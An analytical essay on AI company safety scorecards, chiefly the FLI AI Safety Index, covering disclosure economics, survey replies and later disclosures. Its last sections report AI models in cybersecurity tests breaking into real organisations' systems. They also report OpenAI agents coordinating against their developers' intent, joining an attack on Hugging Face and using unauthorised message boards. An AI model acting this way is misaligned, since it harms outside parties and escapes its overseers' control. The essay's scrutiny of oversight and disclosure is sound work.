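The raters' case is weakest when a company has published almost nothing. FLI's reviewers, for example, gave Fs in governance to companies they knew hardly anything about. Two economics papers published in 1981 contain an argument that could justify such grades: Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*.

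Suppose every company's safety work deserves a score from 0 to 100, with companies spread evenly across that range. Each company knows its own score and can prove it at no cost. It may stay silent, but it can't lie. If every company stayed silent, the public would assume that each deserved the average score of 50. Any company above 50 would then gain by publishing. Once those companies publish, the public knows that the silent ones score between 0 and 50 and assumes a 25, so every company above 25 publishes as well. The assumed score for the rest drops to 12.5, and more companies publish. This continues until only the worst company has no reason to publish, and a sensible public assumes that any company still silent deserves a 0.

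The result changes if publishing harms a company, for instance because competitors learn from it, as Robert Verrecchia showed in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983). Suppose a company with score *t* ends up with the equivalent of *t* − 10 if it publishes. If companies below *t* stay silent, the public gives each of them their average, *t*/2. The two are equal when *t* is 20, so companies below 20 stay silent and the rest publish. If the loss from publishing is 30 points instead of 10, the cut-off rises to 60. The public then can't tell whether a silent company is terrible or somewhat better than average.

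Ronald Dye dropped a different assumption in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). In his model, the public doesn't know whether a company has anything to disclose. If one company in four has never measured its safety work and so has no score to publish, companies with bad scores can stay silent and be mistaken for one of these. With the same even spread of scores, every company that knows its score is below about 33 stays silent, because the public assumes silent companies average about 33.

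Dye's excuse, that a silent company may have nothing to report, works less well for safety tests than for the financial news he had in mind, because a firm can lack news about next year's profits without having done anything wrong. An AI company that has no results on whether its model helps people build biological weapons has failed to run a test it arguably should have run, and that may itself deserve a low grade.

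How much raters can infer from a company's silence depends on how often strong companies publish. Suppose that 60 of 100 companies do strong safety work and 40 do weak work. If 70% of the strong companies and 20% of the weak ones publish, 18 strong and 32 weak companies stay silent. A silent company then has a 36% chance of being strong, well below the 60% chance for a company picked at random from all 100. If only 30% of the strong companies publish, 42 strong and 32 weak companies stay silent. The chance is then 57%, so close to 60% that raters can infer almost nothing from silence.

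| Hypothetical case | Strong companies that publish | Weak companies that publish | Chance that a silent company is strong | Chance that a publishing company is strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most strong companies publish | 70% | 20% | 36% | 84% |
| Few strong companies publish | 30% | 20% | 57% | 69% |
| Weak companies publish unchecked claims | 70% | 60% | 53% | 64% |

The last row drops the assumption that companies can't lie. If weak companies can publish impressive reports without anyone checking them, outsiders can infer little from whether a company publishes. This is why it matters so much that FLI has to take official reports as true. The economic argument for penalising silence only works if outsiders can verify companies' claims, and they can't yet verify most claims about AI safety.

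### Which case fits AI companies

The case for grading what companies publish depends on the item, because companies have much more to lose by publishing some items than others. Even a company with excellent security has good reason to say little about how it protects its model weights. But a company loses almost nothing by publishing its whistleblowing policy, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both published theirs. When a rival withholds its policy, the most likely explanation is that the policy is weak or that the company doesn't much care. FLI's grades are easiest to defend on items like whistleblowing policies.

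Safety frameworks come close to the textbook case. Stelling and colleagues list twelve companies that published frameworks, as they had promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, and six that had not kept the same promise: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. A company knows whether it has a framework, so Dye's doubt doesn't apply. Twelve others published one, so the burden of publishing can't be prohibitive. It is reasonable to conclude that most of the six had no framework worth showing.

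Google DeepMind is a harder case because it publishes a great deal. Its complaint concerns particular pieces of work, and the economic argument counts against it where the company would have lost very little by publishing them. One example is the name of the body that can stop a launch.

The Chinese companies operate under different rules. According to FLI, Chinese law requires AI providers to file their algorithms with regulators, pass security assessments before release, label AI-generated content and record where their training data came from. Penalties run up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover. Providers also follow nominally voluntary technical standards, because regulators refer to them when judging compliance.

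A strong Chinese company therefore has less reason to address the public, because it is the government that can shut it down. This resembles the second row of the table, where readers can infer almost nothing from a company's silence. An F in governance for DeepSeek may reflect little more than a lack of English-language policies that its regulators never asked for.

The legal excuse doesn't cover the most severe risks, however. FLI finds that no binding national rule or standard in China explicitly deals with frontier AI risks, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control. A Chinese company that publishes nothing about these risks therefore can't say that it has already given a regulator the results it was required to share. It may have run the tests and seen no benefit in publishing, but it is at least as likely that it didn't run them. So FLI's Fs in risk assessment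 for Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek deserve more weight than the Fs in governance.

### Whether the raters are neutral

Another objection is that the raters had made up their minds before they looked at the evidence. Axios noted in July 2026 that FLI has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its panellists share its concerns. It named Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj, a professor at HEC Montréal. Russell issued his own warnings at a UN conference that week.

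Axios printed no reply from FLI to this objection. FLI's closest response is its statement that its panellists have relevant expertise and no conflicts of interest. FLI also says the leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address existential safety, but it defends grading companies on it on the grounds that leading researchers have stressed the need to plan for such risks. Neither point fully answers the objection, because a panellist with no financial tie to any company can still have firm views on what the companies should do.

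The panel's worries seem to lower the grades much more than they change the ranking. Those worries should matter most in the existential safety domain, where no company got above a D+. If FLI dropped that domain and averaged the other five, Anthropic would rise from a C+ to a B- and OpenAI from a C to a C+, while Google DeepMind would stay at a C. The order of the nine companies would not change, except that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which are 0.01 apart, might swap places. Anthropic also leads on current harms, where standard benchmarks supply much of the evidence.

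This test can't remove the panel's views from the other domains. Information sharing, for example, includes an indicator for whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks, and a panel of sceptics might see no merit in that. Other raters' decision to put Anthropic first doesn't solve this problem, because SaferAI's criteria deal with catastrophic risks and Stein-Perlman says on his site that he is worried about powerful AI causing an existential catastrophe. A rater who cared mostly about discrimination or copyright might rank the companies differently, and none of these three could show that the ranking was wrong.

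### Why AI Lab Watch stopped

Stein-Perlman launched a redesigned scorecard in May 2025 with a post called *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*. He wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and mostly saw the site as a collection of information. When a reader asked why the site then had so many numbers, he answered that they were much better than nothing and better than any existing substitute. Another reader told him to drop the percentages, calling it silly to give a score based on guesswork, and asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean.

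On AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman says the scores and weights are "largely judgment calls" and that he endorses the words more than the numbers. FLI's averages also come from experts' judgments about how much each fact matters, though FLI publishes them to two decimal places. A reader who wants to know how a company handles a particular risk will learn more from the evidence behind the grades than from the grades.

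Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025. He wrote in a notice that he might return or hand it to someone else, but he gave no reason for stopping. His forum profile later described him as researching donation opportunities, which suggests he moved on to other work. He had defended his own scorecard only months earlier, so any claim that he had lost faith in scorecards would be a guess.

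FLI still uses his list of the companies' safety research as evidence for its existential safety grades. For the July 2026 edition, its staff had to add the newer papers, along with research from companies that AI Lab Watch had never covered.

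## Whether companies answered when raters asked for more

FLI has sent companies a survey before every edition of its index, so companies that think the grades leave out their safety work have had several chances to report it. Google DeepMind did not answer the first two surveys, and after each of those editions it told the press that its work went beyond what the grades reflected. It has answered both surveys since.

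### Who replied

For the first edition of its safety ranking, in 2024, the Future of Life Institute sent six companies 85 questions in seven categories. Some were simple, such as whether all staff must use multifactor authentication. Others were very hard to answer in public, such as the highest probability of a global catastrophe that the company would accept without pausing development. xAI and Z.ai filled in the survey, though neither answered that last question. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta emailed links to material they had already published, and OpenAI declined to provide anything.

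FLI then cut the survey to 34 questions, most of them multiple choice. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), the new version focused on subjects companies publish little about, such as whistleblowing, outside testing and internal use of new models. Companies had from 28 May to 17 June to reply and could skip any question. This time OpenAI took part, along with xAI and Z.ai.

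Anthropic and Google DeepMind first completed the survey for the December edition, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). Meta first completed it in 2026. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) does not list xAI as a respondent, although xAI had answered all three earlier surveys.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
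|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Links only | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Declined | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Links only | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Links only | No | No | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Z.ai | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | No | No | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | Not graded | No | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded | No |
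| Replies | 2 of 6 | 3 of 7 | 5 of 8 | 5 of 9 |

Z.ai is the only company that has answered every time, and it has never scored above a D.

On security, the survey was badly suited to Google DeepMind's complaint. Because FLI publishes the replies, it told companies in 2025 not to send confidential information, which ruled out any detailed account of how they protect their model weights. FLI also dropped the survey's 2024 cybersecurity section, which had asked about penetration tests (in which hired experts try to break into a company's systems), background checks on staff with access to model weights, and the number of people working on security. Only two companies answered in 2024.

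The 2025 survey ended with an open box where companies could add anything. OpenAI used it to describe its security work, including its bug bounty programme, although FLI hadn't asked. Google DeepMind could have used the box to say in general terms what it thought the first edition had missed, but it didn't respond by the deadline.

### What the answers added

The most informative answers were often unflattering. In 2024 xAI reported that it had no cybersecurity experts working on its frontier AI and did not require multifactor authentication or regular security training. When asked whether any internal body reviewed decisions to release powerful models, its respondent wrote "Not E's style", presumably meaning Elon Musk's. When asked whether xAI had an internal audit team, Dan Hendrycks, its safety adviser, began his answer with "I, Dan, look around and go to various random meetings". In its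 grading sheet, the Future of Life Institute reworded this to say that Hendrycks attends various meetings "to oversee developments", which sounds much more organised than what he wrote.

The July 2025 survey produced answers that are easier to compare.

| Subject | OpenAI | xAI | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowing policy | Public | Exists but not public | Preferred not to answer |
| Investigations without management's approval | Yes | No | Skipped |
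| Anonymous reporting | Yes, with technical protections | No | Skipped |
| Outside testing of the flagship model before release | Yes, by five named organisations | No | Yes, but testers not named |
| Outside tests finished before broad internal use | No | No outside tests | Some of them |
| Technical safety staff | Several teams, no numbers | Four people | Confidential |
| Plan for keeping AGI under control | Yes, internally | No, but working on one | Yes, internally |

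Without the survey, nobody outside xAI would have known that when an employee reported a manager, the investigation might need management's approval. xAI said it kept the policy private because it applied only to xAI employees. That is true of most companies' policies and does not explain why outsiders shouldn't read this one.

OpenAI also did more than name the testers when it answered questions on outside testing. It said that organisations testing a model before release need its approval to publish what they found in that period, and that it has the final say on which of their findings go into a system card. It also said that the longest continuous access it had given outsiders to its o3 model was more than two weeks.

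OpenAI also acknowledged that outside testers finished their work on o3 only after many teams inside the company were already using it. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute advised the company to evaluate such risks "before broad internal use rather than after". Frank answers give raters something specific to criticise, which may be one reason some companies were slow to take part.

Companies' replies about their safety teams were least informative for the companies where the answer matters most. FLI had asked for each team's name, purpose and approximate number of technical staff. xAI answered in full, reporting three people on longer-term research and model improvements and one on immediate product safety. OpenAI replied only that it had "multiple teams", although FLI was urging it that month to rebuild the safety capacity it had lost. When xAI stopped answering in 2026, FLI wrote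 that there was no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. A team of four might not have changed that judgement, but readers can no longer tell how many safety staff xAI has, if any.

### Why an answer isn't proof

Several of Z.ai's answers show why raters can't simply add survey replies to a company's record.

In July 2025, Z.ai chose the answer that it had published its safety framework and was putting it into practice. In the same report, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) told Z.ai to publish the framework it had promised at the Seoul summit. A year later, FLI still found no published framework. Z.ai may have misread the question or counted an internal document as published, but its claim to have published the framework was wrong.

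Z.ai also ticked the box saying that it had commissioned outside testing before release, but in the space for details it described a plan, writing that "we intend to share our model" with certain organisations. In 2024, it told FLI that 50 experts worked on cybersecurity for its frontier AI. Later in the same survey, it described an information security centre of 50 people, 48 of whom worked on content security, which it defined as controlling risks in what its models produce. These are probably the same 50 people, and if so, only two of them did what most readers would call cybersecurity.

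FLI's reviewers seem to have discounted claims of this kind. Z.ai said in 2025 that it had fine-tuned its model on dangerous tasks in at least three areas, including biology and cyberattacks, to see what it could do at worst. OpenAI said it had done no such testing on its own model, because it considered tests on a version without safety training sufficient. Z.ai's procedure, as described, was more demanding, but the panel gave Z.ai an F for risk assessment and OpenAI a C. Z.ai was also not among the three companies FLI credited with substantive testing for dangerous capabilities.

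OpenAI and Z.ai also said they each had an internal plan for keeping AGI under control. Z.ai declined to release its plan because its models had not reached that level, while OpenAI linked to a public page about its approach. Both received an F for existential safety. Google DeepMind, which hadn't answered at all, got a D-. So a company that tells raters it has good private work but gives them no way to judge it should not expect a much better grade. This weakens Google DeepMind's complaint, because it suggests that naming the missing work would have helped only if the company had also supplied some evidence.

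Answers that refer to a public event are more credible because anyone can check them. All three companies said they could quickly return a model to an earlier version, but OpenAI cited a time it had done so, after an update made GPT-4o too flattering. Admissions like xAI's are also fairly credible, because a company has little reason to invent weaknesses.

### What Google DeepMind supplied

Google DeepMind replied to the first survey with a list of links arranged under FLI's headings. The links included its safety framework, research papers, watermarking work and interviews with its leaders. FLI could not have learned about any private safety work from them.

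One of the links led to Google DeepMind's account of how it had worked with outside experts to assess the biosecurity risks of AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structure of molecules. The Future of Life Institute's index had no indicator for this public safety work because it covers only general-purpose AI, not specialised scientific models. A company that puts much of its effort into such models will look less careful in the index than it is.

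The Future of Life Institute (FLI) credited Google DeepMind with two improvements: completing the survey for December 2025 and sharing details of its whistleblowing policy. FLI had found no information on that policy in 2024, so Google DeepMind's answers filled a gap in the earlier grades.

It was also modest compared with the complaint, which concerned measures to reduce risk. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) listed two strengths for Google DeepMind, an updated safety framework and strong watermarking, both public. If the company used its two surveys to describe a large body of overlooked testing, nothing in FLI's summaries of its progress suggests that anyone was impressed.

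### What it cost to stay out

In 2024 FLI deducted marks in the transparency domain from companies that chose not to engage with the survey. It told reviewers to ignore participation when they graded that domain, so that no company would lose marks twice. FLI did not name the companies it penalised, but its grading sheet lists Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta as "not engaged with targeted questions in the survey", so the deduction very probably applied to Google DeepMind despite the emailed links.

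The size of the deduction is less clear. The Future of Life Institute calls it "one grade step" in its methodology. This would normally mean about a third of a point in one of the six domains, which lowers the overall score by about 0.055 (0.33 ÷ 6). Without the penalty, Google DeepMind would have scored about 1.61 instead of 1.55 and still received a D+ overall.

In its instructions to reviewers, however, FLI said it would deduct "one grade point", which is three times as much. If it deducted that much, Google DeepMind's score without the penalty would have been about 1.72, just enough for a C-.

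FLI's wording elsewhere in the document supports the larger figure. It had planned a small bonus for xAI and Z.ai because they had weaker models and fewer resources, but dropped the idea. It describes this bonus as a third of a grade step in one place and a third of a point in another. If both descriptions are right, FLI used "grade step" to mean a full point, and its two accounts of the penalty agree.

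| 2024 overall score | As published | Without a penalty of 0.33 in the domain | Without a penalty of 1 in the domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 (C) | 2.19 (C) | 2.30 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 (D+) | 1.61 (D+) | 1.72 (C-) |
| OpenAI | 1.32 (D+) | 1.38 (D+) | 1.49 (D+) |

(Anthropic's last figure is fractionally below 2.3, where a C+ begins.)

A full-point deduction would have mattered more within the transparency domain. xAI came first there with 2.23, ahead of Z.ai with 2.17 and Anthropic with 1.63. Without the deduction, Anthropic would have scored 2.63 and come first. A rater can reasonably count refusal to answer questions as a lack of transparency. But if the deduction was this large, Google DeepMind got its first D+ partly for not filling in a form, and few people who saw the grade in a newspaper would have guessed that.

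In its description of the July 2025 method, FLI no longer mentions an automatic deduction. Survey engagement became one of six indicators in the information-sharing domain, and it is now one of ten. If reviewers weighted those indicators equally, raising a company's survey engagement grade from F to A would have raised its overall score by 0.11 in July 2025 and by less than 0.07 in the two later editions.

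The direct penalty for not answering is probably even smaller than that. Anthropic did not answer the July 2025 survey and still got an A- for information sharing, the best grade of the seven companies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both got a B, although OpenAI had answered and Google DeepMind had not.

The indirect effect of not replying may have been larger. When OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind that month, the Future of Life Institute gave several reasons, including that OpenAI had answered the survey thoroughly and shared more about outside testing. OpenAI scored 2.2 for risk assessment and Google DeepMind 1.8, which accounts for about 0.07 of the 0.34 gap between their overall scores. Some of that 0.07 could reflect facts that Google DeepMind could have supplied but didn't. Even so, a survey reply alone would probably not have kept Google DeepMind in second place.

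### Google DeepMind's scores over four editions

Google DeepMind's overall score rose when it began answering FLI's questions. Its earlier grades may have been too low because FLI lacked information, but the rise alone doesn't establish that.

| Edition | Google DeepMind's score | Survey | Indicators | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 1.55 (D+) | Links only | 42 | 7 |
| July 2025 | 1.76 (C-) | No reply | 33 | 6 |
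| December 2025 | 2.08 (C) | Answered | 35 | 8 |
| July 2026 | 2.01 (C) | Answered | 37 | 7 |

The first rise, of 0.21, came without any survey reply. If FLI deducted a full point in 2024 and nothing in 2025, the end of the penalty could by itself explain 0.17 of the rise. FLI had also replaced many of its indicators and was grading Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 1.5 Pro. Only Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Sneha Revanur and Tegan Maharaj have sat on all four panels.

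The second rise, of 0.32, coincided with Google DeepMind's first completed survey. Probably about half of it came from the safety frameworks domain, where the company went from a D+ to a C+. The survey is unlikely to explain that improvement, because the grade rests mainly on a published document. Risk assessment also improved, from a C- to a C+, and new survey answers about testing could have contributed.

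The survey should have helped most in governance, because of the whistleblowing details, and Google DeepMind's governance grade rose from a D to a C-. But FLI had also moved its lobbying indicator from governance to information sharing. FLI criticises Google DeepMind for lobbying against state AI safety laws, so the company's governance grade might have risen even if it had never replied. Its information-sharing grade fell from a B to a C in the first edition where it earned credit for answering.

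Seven companies appeared in both 2025 editions. The two that began answering, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, gained an average of 0.18. The five whose participation didn't change gained an average of 0.27. DeepSeek, which has never replied, gained the most, at 0.65. Seven companies are too few to show that answering has no effect, but their scores did move a lot for other reasons.

The next edition gives slightly more support to the idea that answering helps a company's score. Meta replied for the first time in 2026 and was the only company whose score rose, from 1.10 to 1.32. xAI stopped replying, and its score fell by 0.52. But DeepSeek's score fell by 0.55 with no change in whether it replied, and the Future of Life Institute credits Meta with a more detailed safety framework, which is public, so raters could have read it without Meta's reply.

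### Whether companies take the survey seriously

Max Tegmark has said that taking part shows companies care about the index, and that the survey affects their internal discussions. He is president of the organisation that sends the survey, so his word alone isn't strong evidence. The growth in replies gives some support to his claim that companies care. All three of the highest-ranked companies now answer, and none did in 2024.

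The timing of Anthropic's disclosures lends some support to Tegmark's account, though the company may have had other reasons for them. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) advised Anthropic to publish its full whistleblowing policy, as OpenAI had done. According to FLI, by December Anthropic had shared details of the policy in the survey and promised to release a public version soon. It has since published one.

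Pressure from elsewhere can have the same effect. OpenAI published its own policy only after journalists revealed how severely its agreements restricted criticism by former employees, and before it had answered any FLI survey. FLI gave Anthropic and xAI the same advice in July 2025. xAI answered one more survey and then stopped, and its governance grade in 2026 was an F.

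## What later disclosures showed about unseen safety work

Some of the safety work that raters couldn't see when they gave their grades has since been disclosed. Google said it had done more testing on one model than its published documents showed. Several later disclosures made companies look worse, because they showed that models had broken into real organisations during safety tests and the developers hadn't noticed for months.

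### The missing model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). When Fortune asked whether the British or American government institutes that test AI had examined the model, the spokesperson didn't say. A day later, when anyone could already use the model for free, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that it had no model card because Google considered the release "experimental".

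Google's six-page card, published on 16 April, didn't mention outside testing. On 28 April Google added a mention of "third party external testers" without naming them, according to the timeline in *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* by PauseAI, a group that campaigns on AI risk. Google published a longer report in late June that didn't name them either.

That August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". On 29 August, 157 days after Gemini 2.5 became public, Google DeepMind replied that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers check its models and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception" (Nolan, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, 2025).

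PauseAI partly conflates whether Google tested the model with whether outsiders could know about it. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Google promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it. PauseAI argues that Google broke the spirit of this promise by publishing its first card weeks late and leaving out external tests. But a company can test a model thoroughly and still publish the results late. If Google's statement of 2 April was true, Google kept its promise, and PauseAI offers no evidence that the statement was false.

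PauseAI's other charge is much stronger. Google had also promised in Seoul to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders take part in assessing its models. For five months it didn't say whether any government had, even when reporters asked. The Seoul commitments let companies withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit. Naming a government institute seems unlikely to do either, and Google eventually named it.

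This episode gives Google DeepMind's complaint about rankings some support. FLI graded Gemini 2.5 Pro in its July 2025 edition, when raters could know only that unnamed outsiders had tested the model. If the UK institute had finished its testing by then, Google DeepMind had relevant safety work that FLI couldn't fully credit. But Google DeepMind could have reported that work in the survey it left unanswered that June, and one more fact about testing would have raised its overall score only slightly.

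Google's reply to the lawmakers also didn't say when the institute had tested the model, how much access it had or what it found. Gemini 2.5 is a family of models, so the reply doesn't establish that the institute tested the Pro version before March. A rater could give Google credit for letting a government body test the model, but couldn't conclude that the model was safer than it had seemed.

Other companies have published late too. OpenAI released the system card for Deep Research, its research tool, weeks after the product. The delay can affect a grade if a rater stops collecting evidence after the product launches but before the card appears. By the time of Gemini 3, Google was naming some of its outside testers.

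### Incidents that came out after the July 2026 grades

FLI's July 2026 edition added an indicator on serious incidents, which counted only evidence available by 3 June. By late September, Anthropic and Google had both confirmed incidents from before that date. In each, a model taking a cybersecurity test reached the real internet and got into outside organisations' systems without permission.

| Incidents | When they happened | When the company found out | When the public found out | How they came out |
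|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first three | April 2026 onwards | 23–24 July | 30 July | Anthropic searched its own records |
| Anthropic, fourth | January 2026 | August | 9 September | Anthropic was gathering records for an outside reviewer |
| Google, three companies affected | May 2026 | End of July | 18 September | The Wall Street Journal asked |

Anthropic began reviewing its test runs two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), six of the 141,006 runs the company reviewed had led to unauthorised access. The two affected organisations it could reach hadn't noticed anything. The earliest incidents date from April and the others came later, so one or more may have happened after FLI's cut-off.

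No rater could have known about these incidents on 3 June, because Anthropic didn't know either. By contrast, companies know about the unseen work they complain raters leave out. FLI gives credit for testing whether models have dangerous capabilities, and these were real tests of that kind, but the controls around them were weaker than a reader would assume from a published list of results. Anthropic conceded that it and the firm that built the tests could have found the problem sooner by checking the internet connections beforehand and monitoring the logs as the tests ran.

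The fourth incident, in January, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and certainly predates the cut-off. Anthropic's first search missed it. The company explains in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it found the relevant records in August while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. If METR hadn't been due to look at the records, Anthropic might have remained unaware of the incident for much longer.

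Anthropic's explanation changed as well. On 30 July it called the incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment, mainly blaming the test set-up rather than the models' behaviour. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still cited poor operational security but added two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. A rater who graded the incidents from the July post alone would have been too lenient on the models.

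Irregular, the security firm that ran the test, told Google about its May incident at the end of July, but Google didn't disclose it until The Wall Street Journal asked in September, according to Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026). Anthropic had alerted Irregular to its own incidents on 27 July, so Google may have found out only because Anthropic had looked for incidents of its own. Google said it had notified the authorities, Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* (2026) reported. It thought a public announcement was unnecessary because the model had done no harm.

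Google also told reporters that its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Google said that Gemini stopped each time it identified a system as real, whereas Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had carried on. If this is right, it is evidence that Gemini's safety training partly worked, and Google could have published it as such. Jack Cable, who runs the security start-up Corridor, was more critical because a model had still gone beyond its task and carried out real attacks.

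Cable has the better argument on disclosure. A company that thinks an incident ended well has an interest in that conclusion, and outsiders can't check it unless they know the incident happened. Anthropic went public within a week of finding its first three cases. Google waited about seven weeks and then answered a reporter. FLI's reviewers couldn't take that difference into account in July, but it should matter in the next edition.

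According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, OpenAI also chose not to disclose that its rogue agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites, which Reuters revealed in early September. On 16 September OpenAI released a new framework for reporting incidents, along with six previously undisclosed examples of misaligned behaviour.

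These disclosures probably wouldn't have changed who came first in July. If FLI's reviewers had lowered Anthropic's grade for current harms by a full point, its overall score would have fallen from 2.66 to about 2.49, still a C+ and ahead of OpenAI's unchanged 2.28. The current harms grade would have dropped from a B- to about a C-, a large change for readers who care about that domain.

### What outside reviewers found in private evidence

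METR has published several judgments based on evidence that companies don't make public. After the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the three had access to about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' reasoning, and they spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with each other, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

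METR originally planned to stay two days, and worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. When METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied far more data, for which it deserves credit. METR says that each return visit led it to expand and revise its report significantly. If it had stopped after the first visit, its report would have been thinner and less accurate, which is a reason to be cautious about brief outside reviews.

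OpenAI set the dates that METR could investigate and could redact non-public information from the report. The two sides agreed not to cover how good OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes were. OpenAI had said in a conference talk that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, before FLI's cut-off, but METR's investigation didn't cover that period. A rater can therefore learn a lot from METR's report about what the agents did, but very little about the internal safety work OpenAI might want credit for.

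METR praised OpenAI as "very forthcoming". It also admitted in a footnote that it had worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of its drafting decisions. It stands by its conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, to analyse the data. The praise is believable because OpenAI handed over much more data when asked, but METR's wish to be invited back is a reason for some caution.

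For its own incidents, Anthropic agreed to give METR access to transcripts from outside the period when they happened, and to let employees share confidential information. The agreement lasts eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. On paper, the agreement is much broader than what OpenAI allowed.

Anthropic has a longer record of letting METR read its private risk assessments. In October 2025 it published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), a trial report on whether its models might sabotage people's work, together with METR's review. METR has since reviewed several other Anthropic reports, and its verdicts have been mixed.

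The harshest review concerned Anthropic's February 2026 claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. Anthropic gave METR extra non-public material, but METR wrote in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that it did not think the report "adequately supports its conclusion". METR was judging Anthropic's argument, so the conclusion could still be true. METR (2026) announced this review on 8 May, almost four weeks before FLI's cut-off, so FLI's panel could have taken it into account.

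METR reviewed the next report, from August 2026, more favorably. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change any of their conclusions during Anthropic's checks. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the AI blogger thezvi summarized METR's position as questioning the method while affirming that the risk is low.

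METR had much more access for its review of the August report's section on automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR again agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe was low. But it also found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

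In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said this was more likely to be too high than too low, but that it was "plausible" the true figure was above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public sentence was defensible, but it left out the uncertainty that a rater would have needed to know about to ask whether the company was near its threshold.

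On the same day, METR published a wider study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores for the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the reviewers could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative.

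Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions. "We redacted a lot," he wrote in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), and he accepted that this makes METR's work harder for others to check. He argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster too, which is a better reason than most for secrecy. Anthropic also let METR publish its conclusion even though it was awkward for the company, whose chief executive had called for the industry to slow down less than two months earlier. But a reader who accepts the 1.9 figure still has to trust METR's judgment of evidence that other outsiders can't see.

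### Why failures are easier to see than successes

These cases can't show how good the companies' unseen work is on average, because failures are more likely to make the news than safeguards that work. If Irregular's test had kept Gemini off the internet in May, no newspaper would have reported it.

The bias can be large. Suppose a company's safeguards face 100 serious challenges in a year and hold in 95 of them. If the public hears about three of the five failures and only one of the successes, the safeguards will seem to fail 75% of the time, when the true rate is 5%.

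Anthropic helpfully published the total number of runs along with its first three incidents. Six bad runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. That rate doesn't measure how often its safeguards fail, because in many of the other runs the model may never have had a reason to leave the test. The total was also incomplete, because Anthropic's first search had missed a set of transcripts.

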